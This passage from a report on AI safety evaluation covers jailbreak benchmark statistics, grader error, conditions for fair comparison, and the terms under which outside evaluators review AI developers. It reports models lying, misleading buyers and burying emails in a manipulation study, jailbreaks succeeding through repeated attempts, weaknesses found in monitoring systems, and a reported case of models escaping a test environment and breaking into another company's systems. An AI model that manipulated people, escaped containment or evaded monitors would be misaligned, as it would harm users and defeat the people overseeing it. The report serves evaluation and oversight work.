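A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. For sexual content, the models gave unsafe answers to 20.31% of the plain requests and 17.67% of the reworked ones, a gap of −2.64 points. For violent crime, the figures were 1.56% and 16.67%, a gap of 15.11 points, even though the rate for reworked requests was slightly lower than for sexual content. A model that already answers plain requests badly has less room to get worse. A model may also have a small gap because it doesn't understand the disguised request. Readers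 therefore need both percentages as well as the gap.

An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in the new version. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this fall as evidence of improved safety, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and graders. The three smallest models in the new version had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure.

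MLCommons set a stricter condition for detailed results. It will publish a single model's result for a category of harm only with a margin of error. A member organisation proposed this condition, arguing that results this sensitive must be accurate. The condition applies in addition to the harm criteria MLCommons uses to decide what is too dangerous to release.

The October release couldn't meet the condition. The grader made more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable, and it outputs only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence. Any margin of error MLCommons calculated would have covered chance variation in the sample but not the grader's mistakes. Each category's result also rested on only 24 original requests. MLCommons plans to publish most of the withheld results once it can calculate proper margins.

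MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model, based on its rate of unsafe answers divided by that of a fixed reference model. A model gets "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate, "Good" if it is up to one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is three times or more. Small differences mostly disappear within these wide bands, and errors that the grader makes equally on all models partly cancel out. Errors that affect some models more than others remain, and two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

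### How many prompts a ranking needs

Suppose a tester gives two models, X and Y, the same 24 hazardous prompts. Model X gives 6 unsafe answers (25%) and Model Y gives 10 (41.7%). A company selling Model X might want to advertise the gap of 16.7 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of 24 prompts:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 24 + 0.417 × 0.583 / 24) ≈ 0.134, or 13.4 points

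The 95% confidence interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −10 to +43 points. This doesn't justify ranking the models, because it is compatible with Model Y being far less safe than Model X, but also with Model X being somewhat less safe than Model Y.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models saw the same prompts. Matching the answers prompt by prompt can give a sharper comparison, but it doesn't make this one conclusive. In the case most favourable to finding a difference, Model Y fails on the same six prompts as Model X and on four others. Only those four prompts distinguish the models. If the models were equally safe, all four would still favour the same model one time in eight.

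With 240 independent prompts and the same two rates, the interval narrows to about 8 to 25 points. The company could then say that Model X gave fewer unsafe answers to prompts of this kind.

Testers often get many answers with less work by writing variants of the same prompts. Ten variants of each of 24 prompts also produce 240 answers, but a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If answers to variants of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same, the tester has to divide the number of answers by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 240 answers then give about as much information as 44 independent ones, so the interval widens to about −3 to +36 and the tester again cannot rank the models. MLCommons has a similar problem, because its testers reworked the same 24 requests many times.

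*Inspect India Evals* (2026) used a much smaller sample, testing models on Indian languages and culture with five questions per run. On resistance to jailbreaks, the best models gave four safe answers out of five and the worst gave two. Equally safe models would differ by at least this much about half the time by chance (p = 0.524). Only one of the five tasks produced a statistically significant difference, with five out of five against one out of five (p = 0.048). Even that is weak evidence, because the test compared the best and worst models after the scores were known, and five tasks were tested this way. The paper calls its results directional and recommends at least 50 questions. Fifty would have been enough to distinguish 80% from 40%, but the interval for the difference between Models X and Y would still include zero at 50 prompts.

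A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends an indifference margin, a gap below which the tester treats two models as equivalent. The paper's example is two percentage points on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. It also calculates a confidence interval for each model's rank, so that a table can show a model as "second to fifth" when the data don't support an exact place. In the invented test with 240 independent prompts, Model X would clear a margin of five points but not one of ten. The tester should choose the margin before seeing the scores, or use separate data to set it, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that the favoured model clears.

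These methods are old and mostly simple, but researchers often skip them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The intervals for Models X and Y assume that the grader marked every answer correctly. Most large tests use an AI model as the grader, and these models make mistakes. MLCommons checked its grader against human marking and found that the grader had marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms.

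A tester who knows how often a grader errs can correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this for graders that mark answers right or wrong, and the same arithmetic works for safe and unsafe answers. If the grader catches a share *c* of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then:

true unsafe rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

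In the version of the test with 240 independent prompts, the measured rates were 25% and 41.7%. If the grader catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones for both models, the corrected rates are about 19% and 40%. The gap grows to 21 points because a grader with the same error rates on both models makes them look more alike than they are.

Now suppose the grader wrongly flags 10% of Model X's safe answers but 25% of Model Y's, perhaps because Model Y writes long refusals that repeat the request. Model Y's corrected rate is then about 26%, and the gap falls to 7 points. The tester must also estimate the error rates from a sample that people have marked, which adds uncertainty. If people mark 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers from each model, the interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +24 points, so the results no longer support ranking one model above the other.

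A grader's overall accuracy won't reveal whether it makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on each, yet on average it puts the harmful rate at 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the second. They also cite earlier research in which graders often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend that testers report the grader's error rates separately for each model.

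The correction only works if the error rates apply to the answers in the test. MLCommons' published rates don't seem to, so readers can't simply put them into the formula. A grader that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even if every answer were safe, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The error rates came from 859 hand-marked answers to 15 requests, and the benchmark as a whole is evidently easier to mark.

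The wording of the grader's instructions alone can change a result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had one AI grader mark them using 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

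The models at the top and bottom of the ranking kept their places, but those in the middle often swapped. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one wording of the instructions (21.1% against 18.7%), but a lower rate with another (15.0% against 16.8%). Wording changed the results by 39.6 points for requests about copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Zhang's study has no human marking to show which wording is right. Zhang suggests that benchmarks could report the range of results across several wordings.

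### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two scores are comparable if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. Statistical tests can't fix a comparison between quantities that don't make sense to compare. In the paper's example, a medical trial compares the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

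Six conditions cover most of the ways in which two AI evaluation results can fail this standard.

| Condition | What the two results need in common | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Each names the exact version and the provider that ran it | A company may advertise a score that belongs to an earlier version |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusal training were both on or both off | A capable model with filters may look weaker than a less capable one without them |
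| Elicitation effort | Similar numbers of attempts, tools, computing time and hours of preparation | The model that got more help looks more dangerous |
| Grader | The same marking rules and the same grader, with known error rates for each model | The gap may come from the marking |
| Baseline | The same human group or earlier model, tested under the same conditions | A model may appear to beat experts who had less time |
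| Population | The same questions, or random samples from the same set, and similar participants if people took part | The gap may come from harder questions or different people |

Population covers more than the questions. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, for example, found different effects in different countries and on different subjects.

Effort is often the least visible of the six. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an existing method. Huang's team had collected 392 answers to each request and judged the one that an automated scorer rated as most harmful. The existing method got one answer per request. A model with a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try has about a 98% chance of giving at least one harmful answer over 392 tries. The two percentages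 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that one method is better.

The researchers then sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers vary more. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies' graders weren't identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the apparent success of clever attacks may come just from repeated attempts.

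The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, recommends always keeping scoring comparable by using the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. If the aim is to test a particular prompt, that prompt should stay the same.

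This is a sensible rule for dangerous abilities, where insisting on identical prompts could lead a tester to underestimate one of the models. It also lets testers work harder on one model than another. A fair compromise is to let the prompts differ but give each model the same effort, such as 40 hours of preparation and five attempts per question. Testers should also tune their prompts on different questions from those they use for the final score, as the network advises. Otherwise the model with more tuning will benefit from prompts that fit the test too closely.

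The network recommends recording the model version, the provider, the safeguards and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. It notes that the same model may have materially different abilities when run by different providers. But its guidance excludes tests of safeguards, studies of how people perform with AI help, and propensity evaluations, so it doesn't formally cover jailbreak benchmarks or counts of manipulative tactics. Governments have not yet agreed on equivalent advice for those.

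### Pass, fail or unknown

Readers need a way to handle a report that leaves out some of the six conditions. AI safety testers could borrow one from research on private inference, which uses cryptography to run an AI model without revealing the user's data to the company that operates it. Researchers in that field compare systems on speed and cost, and they also face the problem of mismatched tests. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) presents a check with eight gates, including the level of privacy, the workload, the network and what the reported cost covers.

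Each gate returns "pass" if the two papers match, "fail" if they conflict, and "unknown" if either paper leaves out the information. One fail makes the comparison "invalid". If there are no fails but at least one unknown, the comparison is "descriptive", so people can discuss the two results together but can't rank them. A pair that passes every gate is "competitive". For example, BOLT and BumbleBee, two systems that researchers often compare, pass six gates. The other two gates are unknown because each paper left something out, so the comparison is descriptive.

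The same check works for the invented laboratory test, in which Model B scored 61% on 120 troubleshooting questions with its safeguards off. The table covers three possible comparisons for that score: Model A's old score of 35%, achieved without tools on 90 different questions; a new run of Model A on the current test; and an outside tester's score for a rival model on the current questions, reported with few details.

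| Condition | Model A, old score | Model A, new run | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Safeguards | Pass | Pass | Unknown |
| Elicitation effort | Fail | Pass | Unknown |
| Grader | Pass | Pass | Unknown |
| Baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Population | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Label | Invalid | Competitive | Descriptive |

A "competitive" label means only that the comparison is fair. If Model A scored 50% on the new run, the comparison would pass all six conditions, but the 95% interval for the 11-point gap would run from −1.5 to +23.5 points. The company would also have to meet a statistical condition before claiming that Model B was better.

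Das and colleagues applied their gates to every pair of 62 published systems. Of the 1,891 pairs, 1,798 were invalid, 92 were descriptive and one was competitive. That pair passed only because one team had rebuilt the other's system and tested it on the same benchmark. Most pairs that failed did so because of real conflicts, not missing details.

AI evaluation reports would probably produce many more unknowns, since many omit basic settings, as *Evaluation Cards* found. Developers could resolve many of these unknowns without creating any hazard, by stating which safeguards were on and how long the testers worked on their prompts.

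The check treats trivial and serious mismatches alike, so a difference of a few minutes in the time allowed to human experts could rule out a comparison just as a different set of questions would. Testers would need to set a tolerance for each condition in advance and justify it.

### Why manipulation rankings did not transfer

Even a perfectly matched comparison covers only the task that the testers used. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, published in June 2026, tested whether a model that manipulates more than its rivals in one setting also does so in others. Zaman and colleagues put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments:

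- **Bargaining.** Two agents divide 100 tokens according to how much each says it values them, and either can exaggerate.
- **Debate.** The model argues for a false claim before a panel of AI jurors.
- **Village commons.** Six agents decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, and each can profit from the others' contributions.
- **Sales.** The model answers a buyer's questions about a product that may have known defects.
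- **Committee.** The model rates job candidates while secretly favouring one of them.
- **Inbox triage.** The model sorts a user's email under a hidden instruction that discourages it from passing on messages about a certain topic.

In each environment, the researchers tested three levels of reward, three levels of difficulty, and five versions of the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to allowing it. The difficulty level determined how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed. They computed the scores from the records using fixed rules, so no AI grader had to decide what counted as manipulation.

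They then ranked the six models in each of the first five environments, using results from the instructions that allowed manipulation. To compare two rankings, they used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. The average over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055. Four pairs had a negative correlation, and none was above 0.55. The model that was most manipulative in debate was the least manipulative in sales.

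Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rate of lying in bargaining, about 9.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 lied at a similar rate. A buyer who had seen only that test would have had little reason to choose between them. In inbox triage, however, Llama buried messages more often than any other model when its instructions allowed it to, and it still buried about a fifth of them when told never to let the topic affect its decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 buried almost none in any version of the test.

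Different pressures mattered in different environments. When manipulation meant misrepresenting what the model would do or taking a manipulative action, the model's instructions or a real penalty had the most influence. When it meant distorting facts, difficulty mattered most. In sales, for example, the models misled buyers more when the product was defective. Zaman and colleagues found this pattern in the first five environments and recorded their predictions for inbox triage before running it. All three main predictions held, but once the researchers allowed for the small number of environments, the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.106).

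The evidence against a single ranking also has limits. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before it can be distinguished from chance, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship between any two tasks. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the environments measured different things. The debate score was the change in the jurors' beliefs, which is closer to efficacy, while the others mostly counted the model's own conduct, which is closer to propensity. The study had no human participants and mostly used one wording of the instructions for each condition, though the effect of the instructions changed little when the researchers tried other wordings in two environments.

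The study is still a good reason not to publish a claim that one model is "less manipulative" than another based on a single task. A developer with results from five environments could report only the one that favoured its model without saying anything false. A better claim would name the task, as in "gave fewer misleading answers to buyers in a sales test", and give the results from every other environment the developer tried. Zaman and colleagues point out one benefit of unstable rankings, which is that an attacker can't use their results to find the most manipulative model for a particular job.

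### Whether strict gates hide too much

A hospital or government department that has to choose a model this month can't wait for results from 240 independent prompts. If it learns only that Models X and Y are "not comparable", it may choose on price. Model X's 6 unsafe answers against Model Y's 10 are weak evidence, but they favour Model X. For a buyer with no other information, the odds that Model X is safer are roughly nine to one, so the buyer should choose it if both models cost the same.

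Regulators can make a similar complaint. The margin-of-error gate is holding back the results on child sexual exploitation that experts told MLCommons would be valuable. Those experts may prefer a rough figure now to a precise one next year.

But an organisation that publishes hundreds of results is in a different position from a buyer who weighs one privately. Eight models form 28 pairs, which makes 308 comparisons across eleven categories of harm. If all eight models were equally safe, a test at the usual 95% level would still report a "significant" difference in about 15 of those comparisons. Companies would advertise the differences that favoured them, and few readers would know that the other 293 comparisons showed no significant difference.

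A gate can also limit what a tester claims without hiding the data. For example, the tester could publish both counts, the interval and the label "descriptive", but leave out the ranking. A Norwegian case study in *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might work. The researchers built SimpleAudit for organisations that need to compare models in a language or sector without a suitable safety benchmark. One AI model plays the user, and another grades the conversation. The researchers treat scores as comparable only if the scenarios, marking rules, simulated user, grader, settings and number of repetitions are the same.

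One evaluation compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios at four matching sizes, repeating each test ten times. Borealis had the higher average safety score at every size, though its lead at the smallest size could have been due to chance. At the largest size it also had fewer critical failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%). In the language category, however, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. An agency mainly concerned with written Norwegian might therefore choose differently from one that cares most about health advice. The best Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100, so the claim that it is "safer than Gemma" could be true even if the model is unsafe.

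Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting the scores, the differences, the rate of critical failures, the uncertainty and the choice of grader together, without reducing them to a ranking. A buyer learns much more from this than from a withheld result, but has to understand intervals and decide which failures matter. The researchers' tests of the tool also show how much the set-up can affect a comparison. The smallest grader they tried marked 44% of severe failures as minor or harmless, and a very strong simulated user made every model fail so often that the differences between them disappeared.

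Developers could also use a gate as an excuse to avoid publishing unfavourable comparisons. A company that changes its tests with every release can always say that the old scores aren't comparable. OpenAI's warning about older scores in its GPT-6 Astra report is accurate, but readers still want to know whether the new model is more dangerous than the last one. When a developer changes a test, it should run the previous model on the new version, or say that it did not and why. Running the previous model usually costs far less than recruiting human experts, although it is impossible once the company has retired that model. The rule should apply whether or not the comparison favours the new model.

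The strictness of a gate should depend on how the comparison will be used. A buyer choosing between two similar products loses little if one product's apparent lead turns out to be wrong. A mistake does much more harm when a developer uses a comparison to justify weaker protection. Some companies' safety policies let them relax their own requirements if a rival has released a similarly capable model without equivalent safeguards. A comparison used for that purpose should meet every condition, and its margin of error should account for the grader's mistakes.

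## Who sees the withheld evidence, and who can stop publication

Whether a comparison meets these conditions often depends on evidence that the public can't see, such as the testers' prompts or the answers they marked. Developers and test organisations can let someone else examine that evidence. They can obtain a signed statement from an outsider, admit auditors, share material with government institutes, or let assessors work inside the company. How much a reader can rely on each arrangement depends on its terms.

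### Attestation

An attestation is a published statement in which an independent party confirms it has seen withheld evidence and explains what it concluded. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestations for details that are too hazardous to publish. The developer leaves the detail out of its model report, gives it to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. STREAM flags the criteria most likely to need an attestation, but a developer may use one for any detail it reasonably believes the public is better off not knowing.

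In the invented example, the company might withhold the techniques that brought Model B's score up to 61%. It could send them to an institute and print a statement like this:

> The company gave us all the prompts and tools it used to test Model B, and 200 of the model's answers that we chose at random. Two of our staff spent six days on them. We think a skilled attacker would get little more out of the model than the testers did. We did not run the model ourselves. The company removed one sentence from this statement, which does not affect our conclusion.

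Readers still can't check the techniques, but they can see how much work supports the conclusion and where it is weak. If the company had written only that "an independent institute reviewed our methods", readers couldn't tell whether the institute had spent just an hour on a summary.

The main weakness is that the developer picks the independent party. If one institute is unconvinced, the developer could approach another and publish only the favourable statement. Requiring the developer to list everyone it asked would fix this.

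METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published something close to an attestation when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages that are missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence.

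An attestation covers only the version the reviewer read, so a company could change its report afterwards and keep the endorsement. To address this, METR (2026) promised another review if Anthropic's final text changed in a way that materially affected METR's opinions.

METR used a shorter statement for its study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states in one sentence at the top that, except where noted, none of the four companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. Any reviewer could add such a sentence with almost no effort, and it would reveal nothing to an attacker.

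### Auditors for a private benchmark

In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the tester holds the withheld evidence, not the companies whose models it tested. Only authorised reviewers may see it. Those reviewers could settle questions that the published figures leave open, such as whether the grader made more mistakes on some models than on others.

MLCommons decides who counts as authorised, so it chooses the people who check its work. It has a good reason to be selective, since a developer that obtained the attacks could train its models to pass. But its members include AI developers, and an outsider may wonder whether a critical academic would get access as easily as a friendly one. MLCommons could address this without disclosing any attacks by publishing the names of its reviewers, their conclusions and the number of applicants it turned away.

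An auditor also has to describe problems without revealing the withheld material. The auditor can easily publish a finding that the grader marks too many of one model's refusals as unsafe, but may have to give readers a vaguer version of an objection to a particular weapons request.

### Sharing with government institutes

Government institutes can employ people with security clearances, who can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons, so they are a natural choice to see the most hazardous evidence. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version and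 built an attack that worked about half the time.

The public learned about this from OpenAI's own post. That is reasonable for a software flaw, because the company needs time to fix it, but it means the account comes from the organisation with the most to lose, which can decide how much to tell.

Institutes often see less than their official status suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators usually get "black-box" access, meaning they can question a model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. They often can't verify the information companies give them, and they have days to do the work instead of weeks. The UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

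The paper proposes three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information. AL3 gives full access, including the ability to train the model further. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in abilities. It reserves AL3 for cases such as a step-change in abilities or a release decision that depends on the results. An attestation that gave the access level and the number of days of testing would help readers judge a reassuring result, since a hurried test with shallow access is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

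These agreements are voluntary, so a company can offer less access next time if it dislikes the findings. An institute also answers to a government, which may have its own reasons for withholding a result.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works in the developer's offices, usually on the developer's computers, with access similar to that of staff who assess risk. Bank supervisors and nuclear regulators already station inspectors this way. The arrangement suits sensitive evidence because the documents never have to leave the building. The assessor can also ask engineers in person about unexpected findings.

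Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, trace the practice to March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. Their September paper sets out four options for publication:

| What the assessor publishes | What the public learns | Main drawback |
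|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that the assessment happened | The developer faces no public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Readers may take the visit itself as a sign of safety |
| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access received, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | All of this, with the methods, the evidence and unresolved questions | It takes longer to prepare and could expose weaknesses or trade secrets |

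With either kind of report, a developer may insist on an exit clause that lets it block the findings as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. An agreement that promises a detailed report can therefore end in a statement of only those facts, and this would happen most often when the findings were bad. The argument for the clause is that companies might otherwise refuse to take part, which is plausible while assessments are voluntary.

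Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports from the assessor at least every three months, which the developer could not block. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to limit redactions to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. The assessor would tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions, and the developer would publish its response to each main recommendation.

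Earlier assessments fell short of this. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The published report explained the significance of its redactions, but OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

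The same two groups, METR and Redwood, accepted tighter terms for a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary could not tell whether a finding was missing. Both groups expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

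### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it can't share all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR got the strongest terms. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes six METR employees with Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information.

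This comes close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The right to question redactions matters because "narrowly defined" is open to interpretation. If Anthropic removed a finding as commercially sensitive, METR could tell readers that it disagreed, and Anthropic would have to defend the decision in public. The company had moved some way to reach this point. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

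Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- Evaluators in the third tier, which METR occupies, have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

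SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It is in the first tier, which has the weakest right to publish.

Caution about details is most justified in biology, but a right to redact would be enough for Anthropic to remove them. The approval requirement also covers SecureBio's conclusions, such as a view that the company's tests were too easy. Anthropic has let SecureBio publish a pilot review of an earlier report, and has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current one. Until it expands those rights, a reader who sees no review from SecureBio can't tell whether the work is unfinished or Anthropic refused permission.

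### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The four agreements differ, and the assessors' own announcements describe some of them most clearly.

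Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether the company's models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Apollo considers it essential that it be allowed to explain the terms and limits of its work publicly, a condition it calls "meta-transparency."

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and other unwanted behaviour. Of the four projects, this one is the most relevant to manipulation evaluations. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

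*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

| | What it examines | Limits on access | What it can publish |
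|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees | Two reports, subject to redaction, with an explanation of how the redactions affect its conclusions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, with a monitoring review planned | The selected run and agreed resources, within which METR sets its priorities | Its own findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
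| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests, including tests for manipulation | A handful of models and selected tests | A report under its own editorial control, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Whatever its monitoring and debugging work requires | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

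Apollo and Transluce have different redaction terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, which is a very wide category because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

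Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If that model turned out to be unusually manipulative, the public wouldn't hear about it from Transluce. The rule covers harmless results as well as hazardous ones, so information hazards can't be the reason for it.

Transluce has some protection against a result being suppressed. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which extra access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The committee is independent of management but is part of the tested organisation. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body.

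### Delays and employees' testimony

A request to delay publication can be legitimate. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Software disclosure allows delays for the same reason, but that reason applies only to findings that someone can fix and an attacker could use. It doesn't apply to a finding that the company's tests were too easy. A delay should also have a public end date, as the entries in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws do. Otherwise a series of short delays could keep a finding unpublished until after the model is retired.

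Apollo's agreement also has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

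Under this rule, unlike in STREAM, the tested company itself attests. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misremember, but also gives the company some control over testimony about itself.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest people. If any other employee contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). An employee with a complaint about a suppressed test would therefore have to expect the company to find out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

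Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessor's team. Transluce states that OpenAI can screen Transluce staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are ordinary reasons to turn somebody away. But a company could also use such a screen to exclude its harshest critics.

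### Limiting the result by limiting the scope

Two weeks into the arrangement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly over how much the team could examine. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

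Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale, a safety non-profit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

The dispute exposes a weakness in rules about redaction. A company that has promised never to remove an unfavourable finding can still prevent one by restricting what the assessors examine. The report would then be honest but uninformative, and the company could truthfully claim that it had censored nothing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a partial safeguard. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it could be unfavourable. Only a record of requests and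 refusals, such as Transluce has promised, would show whether OpenAI was keeping to that agreement.

Such a record would be useful even if assessors found nothing wrong, because "we found no sign of manipulation" is weaker evidence if the company refused to share the transcripts most likely to contain it.

### Providers that opt out of a benchmark

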